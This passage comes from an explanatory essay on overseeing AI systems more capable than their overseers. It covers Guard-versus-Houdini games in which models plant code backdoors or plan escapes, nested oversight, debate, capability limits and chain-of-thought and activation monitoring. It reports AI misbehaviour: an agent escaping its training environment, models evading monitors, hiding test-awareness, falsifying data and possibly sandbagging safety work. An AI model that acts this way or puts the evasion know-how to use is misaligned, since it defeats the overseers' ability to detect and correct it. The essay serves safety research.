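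Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result about zero-sum games. If an AI system's public advice always lets the defender work out the best strategy, then an attacker who can solve every problem the defender can, as well as certain standard equations, can always work out the attacker's best strategy too. A defender who plays the best strategy still gets the guaranteed result, as a guard who randomises well does, and loses only the chance to benefit from the attacker's mistakes. The theorem does not apply to private advice. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government time to act by reporting the weaknesses in cryptography privately and keeping their methods secret.

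The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience works best against attackers who leave the defenders able to recover. Criminals usually want money and have no reason to destroy society. An AI system that expected people to recover and shut it down would have a reason to prevent the recovery, and might wait to act until it could. If the best defensive tools ran on the same system, or on others that would cooperate with it, people would lose those tools when they needed them.

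Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system would get that far. They expect organisations to give AI systems power gradually, as the systems prove reliable in less important work, and to keep controls such as limited access and automatic shutdowns. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good tools at tasks like forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

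The results in mathematics and cryptography do not refute that last claim, which is about different skills. But a system that is superhuman only at finding weaknesses in computers could gain access that nobody chose to give it. Extending trust gradually is also less reassuring if a system can recognise when people are testing it. The case for resilience is strongest while defenders' systems are about as capable as any attacker's, and much weaker against a hostile system far more capable than any other.

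### Goals that do not conflict with ours

People would not need to defend themselves against an AI system whose goals did not conflict with theirs, though it could still make mistakes.

Finding out whether a system has such goals is difficult. Good behavior does not rule out a treacherous turn, and nobody has a formal definition of acceptable goals that a proof checker could use. Interpretability researchers try to identify a system's goals by examining its internal activity, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle the question.

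## Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseers

Overseers who cannot determine an AI system's goals can still judge its output. But the system may be better at writing a flawed program or plan than they are at spotting the flaw. Scalable oversight methods try to make up for the overseers' disadvantage, often by having other AI systems help them. Engels and colleagues, whose model of general and game ratings appeared in the first section, measured how well overseers do as the capability gap grows.

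### The Guard and the Houdini

The researchers call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, after the escape artist. In early 2025 they had 14 language models play four games, with nearly every model taking both roles in every game. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

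In the party game Mafia, one player, the Houdini, secretly belongs to the Mafia, and five villagers are the Guards. Each night the Houdini eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote to expel a suspect. Models with more general ability played both roles better, but their ratings rose more steeply as villagers, so extra ability helped more with catching a liar than with lying.

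In Debate, two models (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks one. The Guard wins by choosing the correct answer. Better models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. This is probably because each question has a debater on both sides, so greater persuasiveness helps the right answer as well as the wrong one. The result comes from 20 questions about common misconceptions. Two other sets of 20 gave similar results, and on a fourth set neither role improved much.

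In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes the usual tests but gives a wrong result for one chosen input, and the Guard reviews the code. The Houdinis' ratings rose steeply, while the Guards' ratings hardly rose at all. The better Houdinis more often produced a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it. Guards caught working backdoors about as often regardless of which Houdini wrote them. The Guards also started ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis did not get much past a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards.

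Wargames is set at a fictional company that is close to building a human-level AI system. The Houdini plays that system and tries to escape, while the Guard plays the software that monitors it. In each of five rounds, both sides list five actions, and another model narrates and decides what happens. Models with greater general ability did better as the Guard, but hardly any better as the Houdini.

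Engels and colleagues suggest that the stronger Houdinis gained little because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator may also have limited their gains, because a plan succeeds in this game only if the narrator judges that it would work. A strongly uncontainable Houdini, whose plan relied on facts the narrator didn't know, would therefore lose, whereas a real computer runs the instructions it receives whether or not anyone finds the plan convincing. The narrator also reused stock ideas. In 12% of the games, the scientist whom the AI system tried to manipulate was a Dr. Anya Sharma, who seems to be a character from a chatbot website.

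### A chain of overseers

If one overseer cannot supervise a much more capable AI system, a series of overseers might be able to. In nested oversight, people use an AI system they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger system and have it supervise the next. Every stage has to succeed, because a system that evaded its overseer would go on to supervise others.

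Whether shorter steps are worth the extra chances of failure depends on the game. Suppose that each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both Guards and Houdinis, which means that both slopes equal 1. With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

1/(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^n

G is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D is the final Houdini's lead over the first Guard at the game. If a Guard and a Houdini have the same general ability, the Houdini leads by D − G points, so the game favours the Guard when D is smaller than G.

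Suppose the general gap is 400 points, but the first Guard and the final Houdini are evenly matched at the game, so D is zero. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each Guard has a 76% chance of winning, and both win 58% of the time. The success rate falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four, because the added risk of failure from more steps now outweighs the benefit of making each step shorter.

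The game in that example would favour the first Guard by 400 points against a Houdini of equal general ability. In a neutral game, the final Houdini leads the first Guard by 400 points, so a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each Guard wins 24% of the time, and both win only 6% of the time.

Extra steps therefore help only when the game gives the overseer a large enough advantage. At a general gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the Guard would win more than about 73% of games against an equally able opponent, which corresponds to an advantage of about 174 points.

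Under the formula, if D stays at zero while the general gap grows from 400 to 800, the best chance of success rises from 58% to 88%, using five steps. A Houdini that is 800 points more capable in general but no better at the game must be playing a game that suits Guards extremely well, so the weaker Houdinis along the way are easy to beat. In practice, a larger gap does not help overseers, because a more capable Houdini is usually better at the game too.

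Engels and colleagues then estimated the success of nested oversight in their own four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
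| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best by a wide margin, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Wargames ranks last even though its Guards improve faster than its Houdinis, presumably because the Guards start so far behind. Most of the estimates fall further as the capability gap grows.

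The percentages for a 400-point gap are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The estimates extend straight lines past the data and assume that skill never levels off. In Backdoor Code, the weakest Guards still stopped the strongest Houdinis about half the time, and the estimated fall to 10% lies beyond the tested range.

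The researchers also told the models to deceive or escape, which may bring out less cunning than a system would show in pursuing its own goal. The tasks were simple enough that people could often see the backdoors at once. No experiment ran a whole chain, and in a real one the steps might not be independent, since two Guards from the same company could fail in the same way. The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. The results are better evidence that the chance of success varies a great deal between kinds of oversight than of what that chance is in any real case.

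Developers may also need to succeed more than once. If each new generation of systems carries the same risk of failure, their chance of avoiding failure altogether shrinks with each one. If a new generation arrives every six months and each has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about three years. With a 1% chance of failure, this takes about 34 years. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires the yearly chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000. A reactor that only just met this standard would have an even chance of running for 6,900 years without such damage.

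### Debates, consultants and weak judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped it would let a judge settle questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Suppose an AI system claims that 1,024 payments add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look at only one payment. The system has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. An opposing system that knows the figures points to a half with a wrong subtotal, and the first system has to split that half again. After ten rounds the two systems are arguing about a single payment, and the judge looks it up.

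In this example, a liar loses to an honest opponent however clever the liar is. Dung and Mai note that mathematical versions of debate have similar guarantees even against much stronger opponents, but only under idealised assumptions. Many real questions do not split up as neatly as a sum. An honest debater may also know that a long argument's conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

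Most early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they had not read, with human experts as debaters and advisers. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

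*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant in these comparisons had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The AI systems that people actually consult are usually right more often than that. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a judge who accepts everything it says will also be right 95% of the time, which is more accurate than the judges were in any of the debates. But that judge will also accept all of the adviser's errors, which may not matter much if the errors are honest and scattered. A hostile system could be truthful about everything except the one answer that served its purpose, and the judge's average accuracy would still look excellent.

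The same paper reports that many of the human judges' errors in consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. It therefore proposes that a person accept a model's answer only if the answer passes certain checks, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, so how persuasive the model sounds makes no difference.

An overseer can sometimes check a claim despite lacking an ability that the other party has. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks his friend whether he swapped them. A friend who can see a difference will always know, while one who is lying has to guess and has less than a 1% chance of being right seven times in a row. By repeating the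 test, the man can become confident that the colours differ without seeing the difference himself. Nobody knows how to design a test like this for a claim such as "this medical research plan is safe".

Another approach is to let a weak supervisor train a strong system. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which is two generations older. On language tasks, the trained model often did much better than its supervisor and came close to GPT-3.5. The method worked better when the training also reinforced the strong model's own predictions. Research that Dung and Mai cite suggests that the strong model learns simple patterns from the examples its supervisor gets right.

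This can succeed because the strong model already knows a good deal about the task, and because it is hard to learn a rule that reproduces scattered mistakes. If a supervisor marks a random 20% of answers wrongly, the simplest pattern in its marks is still the difference between right and wrong answers. If it instead approves everything that sounds confident, the simplest pattern may be confidence, and a strong model will learn to sound confident. The experiment also provides little evidence about how a strong model would behave if it understood the training and wanted to resist it.

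Later research has tried to provide guarantees for overseeing agents as they work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that favour cautious actions with conformal prediction, a statistical technique for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit. Conformal methods set their thresholds using past cases and usually assume that future cases will be similar. An agent that behaved well in the past cases because it recognised them as tests would break this assumption.

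Scalable oversight remains mostly a subject of research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Companies have begun to apply AI control, which aims to limit what a model can do even if it is hostile. According to the same paper, nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety argument based on control, and control techniques do not indicate when the risk from automated research has become too high.

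### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods need somebody who can eventually tell a good answer from a bad one. Even experts can get this wrong when they mark work in their own field. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer the specialist already knew. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, appeared to get several of them wrong. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answers to the problems with corrected solutions all turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

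The errors came to light because the problems had numerical answers that were almost impossible to guess. Disagreements were obvious, and the specialists could recheck their work. Training a model on the original answers would have penalised it for being right and rewarded it for repeating the specialists' mistakes.

As a model improves, its disagreements with an answer key become more likely to reflect errors in the key. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and that the key and the model err independently and never give the same wrong answer. If the model is right half the time, it is right in only about 5% of their disagreements. If it is right 98% of the time, it is right in about 71% of them, and an overseer who keeps siding with the key in these disagreements will usually be wrong.

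It makes sense for overseers to give a system the benefit of the doubt after it has been right many times, just as they might assume that a strong chess player has a reason for giving up a queen. But a hostile system could earn that trust with correct answers and exploit it later. The specialists avoided this problem by redoing the calculations instead of deferring to Astra, which is a good policy when there is time.

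Overseers often will not have time to check all of an AI system's work. Astra attempted all 50 problems for a total of $116. A leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, so repeating all the work could take close to 50 days, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on how people could oversee very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated research. Overseers can reduce the work by checking samples and using automated checks. For example, Chandra and colleagues used an automated analysis to look for signs that agents without web access had escaped their isolated environment.

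Physicists can still judge AI systems in physics. The problems in the study required known techniques, not new theories. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents have poor taste in choosing problems and are bad at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. Without web access, Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible. The specialists are still better than the agents at deciding what to calculate, even if they now make more mistakes in the calculation. Astra also did not try to deceive anyone, so the study shows how often careful people can be wrong about honest work, which is easier to judge than dishonest work.

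### Limiting the gap itself

If oversight gets harder as the gap in capability between AI systems and their overseers grows, developers could try to keep that gap from growing too large. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to every leading developer so that cautious ones do not fall behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment,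 and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

A limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued eight days earlier for perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of

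−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would score 0.51. Developers usually measure this score after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

Perplexity has some advantages for overseers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Overseers can use it without guessing in advance which dangerous skills to test for. They can also measure it before a model is trained to pursue goals, when the model is probably less likely than a finished system to do badly on purpose.

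Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's models are approaching that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the log-perplexity scores OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from its own code. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate but less than seven weeks at the recent one, leaving people very little time to study one set of new abilities before the next arrives.

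Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If the first divides the page into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would still need to agree on a text, keep it out of everyone's training data, and let someone check the results.

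Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and described three drawbacks. The most basic is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

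Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of giving models unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also reports a warning in Kaplan's post that companies could use the time before a limit loosens to find better ways of training.

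These are objections to relying on one number, and Pachocki had already proposed basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant here because it comes closest to measuring the gap between a system's skill at evading oversight and its overseers' skill at detecting evasion. A hostile system would also have more reason to falsify this measurement than the others.

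Even a perfectly measured limit on the capability gap between an overseer and an AI system would not make oversight safe by itself. Under the rating model of Engels and colleagues, with both slopes equal to 1, a Guard (the overseer) in a neutral game has only a 50% chance of stopping a Houdini (the system being overseen) of the same general ability. To raise that chance to 99%, the game has to favour the Guard by about 800 points. With that advantage, the Guard would win 91% of the time against a Houdini 400 points more capable, but only 50% of the time against one 800 points more capable. A limit on the gap therefore helps most when the form of oversight already favours the overseer.

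OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it has not proposed a number. Constantin notes that its statement also does not specify who would check that developers comply, or what would happen if one did not. Pachocki suggests that developers should stay below the limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects current auditing to become less effective as models approach the limit, and the models to get better at recognising tests. Developers would then have to use tests that the models might recognise to decide whether the new monitoring method worked.

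## Reading an AI system's plans from its reasoning and internal activity

The overseer of an AI system can often see more than its actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the computers they run on hold every number the models calculate. An overseer who can read a plan in the written reasoning or in these numbers does not have to predict it, and so does not need to be as good at planning as the system.

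Monitoring such notes can make a misbehaving agent much easier to catch. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of its researchers played the part of a misbehaving model at Anthropic and got past the company's monitors. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

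A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, perhaps a hundred of them. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so a calculation that needs 300 steps in strict order will not fit into one pass through 100 layers. The model can get around this by writing down an intermediate result and reading it on the next pass. People do the same with arithmetic. Most adults can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 7,468 × 8,391. (The limit would matter less for a model that could repeat its internal steps many times before writing anything.)

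In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning when the model needs it to do the task, because the real steps then have to appear in the text. If the model can do the task without writing, its reasoning may be a justification that it produced after settling on an answer.

Other results from 2025 are roughly what this would predict. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Emmons and colleagues attribute such omissions to questions that the models could answer without writing anything. On harder coding tasks, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor could very reliably catch leading models cheating by reading their reasoning.

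But the reasoning can leave out important influences even when the model needs it, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed. They gave four openly available models hard problems, including a difficult medical diagnosis. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then removed one fact from the patient's record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model was right. This gives a minimum for how many of the correct answers the fact influenced:

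share influenced ≥ (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it)/accuracy with the fact

If a model answers correctly 50% of the time when given a fact and 40% of the time without it, the fact must have influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. In one experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

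The models probably needed to write down only part of the work. For instance, a model might convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then account for the patient's sex in a single pass, without writing that step down. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be dependable when the behaviour the overseer wants to detect itself requires many sequential steps. Planning to break out of a data centre probably requires them, but slightly biasing financial advice may not, so an overseer could read all of the written reasoning and miss the bias.

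### Models that write less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in how much monitors can learn from the model's written reasoning, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests Astra did a task, and a second model then answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI scored this monitor with a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms:

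score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. One that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions, and they generally did better when Astra wrote more reasoning. But Astra tends to write less than Sol, and sometimes writes none. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, much of the difference between the two models disappeared, but it remained in two sets of tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning appeared to support those answers independently. Yet Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did.

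Astra writes less partly because it needs to write less. OpenAI found that it could do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning. Tests by AISI suggest that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen the same thing in Claude Mythos 5.2. This is a serious problem for the argument that hard tasks leave a written trail, because that argument applies to tasks that are hard for the model, and fewer tasks are hard for a more capable model.

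When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, though it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

Overseers who cannot rely on a model's reasoning can still watch its actions. OpenAI thinks this would be enough to catch many highly destructive actions. Watching actions helps much less if a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, which might partly restore overseers' ability to rely on it. OpenAI is investigating similar methods.

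Even informative reasoning is useless if nobody reads it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running at the time. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity during the attack, and METR could not query the model afterwards.

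### Turning internal activity into words

A model's internal activity might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. People can see all the numbers inside a neural network but do not know what they mean, as a guest explains in an interview by Robert Wiblin. The most relevant numbers here are activations, the intermediate results at each layer. For each token, a layer's activation is a list of thousands of numbers.

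The simplest tool for reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, is a probe, which tests for one chosen concept, such as deception. Researchers record activations from many examples that involve the concept and many that do not. They then choose weights so that multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a high total when the concept is present and a low one when it is absent.

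This takes so little computation that a company can run probes on a vast amount of activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses probes first, then a reviewing model, then automated investigation and finally people. The later stages are necessary because harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a reviewing model with the same error rates checks everything the probe flags, about eight harmful actions and 100 harmless ones will reach human staff. Staff can check all of these in a day, but the probe and the reviewing model will have missed about two harmful actions.

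A probe also finds only the concepts people thought to look for, so it can miss an unfamiliar plan. Other tools are more open-ended. Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. It estimates how small changes in an activation affect later calculations, averages these estimates over many pieces of text, and uses the average to translate activations into words. If somebody asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model might represent "France" at a middle layer without writing it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that ignores groups of activations that mostly add noise and is better at finding such intermediate steps.

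Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a model to answer, in whole sentences, questions about activations placed in its prompt. The training questions had known answers, such as what hidden instructions the original model had received. An overseer can then ask new questions in plain English. These oracles matched or beat earlier methods in tests of auditing models. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle cannot report.

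Another method needs no answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a short English description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the original numbers and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rebuilt ones, training tries to reduce

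error = (h₁ − r₁)² + (h₂ − r₂)² + …

The error can become small only if the description contains much of the information in the activation. The researchers start by training the pair on descriptions written by another language model (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Its descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

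But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, and a false description can do that too. For example, "a letter from a nurse in Leeds" may lead to almost the same numbers as "a letter from a doctor in Leeds". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. Overseers can check such claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model intends.

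Good behavior in a test is weak evidence if the model recognizes the test, so it helps overseers to know when a model suspects one. Models sometimes reveal this suspicion in writing. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Astra expressing awareness of being in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, said that because Astra so often showed awareness of being evaluated, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. With a tool that also detects unwritten suspicions, overseers could tell which other results to discount, but they still wouldn't know how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

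Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text is more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change of focus a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

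Overseers can stop a theft without knowing everything the thief is thinking. They would need a much more complete picture to be sure that no theft was planned, because a monitor could have missed the signs of a plan even if it found none.

### Understanding a plan after reading it

An agent's reasoning usually contains more than a list of actions. If it also reveals the agent's aim, overseers can stop a plan that they would never have expected to work. The bank guards who did not know that fingers warm a keypad could have read a list of the thief's actions and still let the thief in. But if the thief's notes said "photograph the keypad to get the code", the guards would know what the thief wanted, even if they thought the method was absurd. This would not help a chess player, who already knows that the opponent wants to win.

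However, the aim may be hard to find. An agent partway through a long task has little reason to keep restating its purpose, and the relevant remarks may be scattered across the work of many agents. When agents write as many messages as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, other AI models have to do most of the reading, and people then have to trust those models, as in nested oversight.

New ideas may also translate badly. Suppose a tenth-century scholar could read the thoughts of an engineer designing an air conditioner. Having no word for a compressor, the scholar might write "a bellows that makes the room cold", which sounds like a mistake. Tools that learned to describe activations from human language will probably have similar trouble with a concept that no human has had. They should do better with new combinations of familiar ideas, which include most of the unintended routes that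 AI agents have found so far.

Sometimes there is no plan to read yet. The airport driver chooses a new route only after seeing the traffic. Overseers therefore have to keep reading for as long as the agent acts, and respond in time. People can discuss what to do if the warning comes a day before the harm, but only an automatic block will help if it comes a second before.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

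Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models whose goals or behavior conflict with what their developers intended. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. In making its case, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

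Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

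The review was relatively lightweight because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. An earlier assessment also relied partly on evidence other than safeguards. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

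Limited ability can keep the risk low even when monitoring is poor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 2% chance that it could succeed if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that its monitors would miss the attempt. The chance of a catastrophe is then

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05%

If a later model had a 50% chance of being able to succeed, the result would rise to 1.25%. Returning it to 0.05% would require monitors that miss only 2% of attempts instead of half. They might well miss more than half, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. Training that made models less likely to attempt harm could offset this. Astra seems to break rules less often than Sol, but such improvements are harder to confirm as models become more aware of tests.

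These limits on ability may not last long. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. OpenAI expects that if monitorability keeps falling as it did with Astra, its current monitoring systems will soon be much less reliable at detecting many kinds of misbehavior. It says it will not let monitoring deteriorate past a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends beyond its training, but the system card does not specify that limit.
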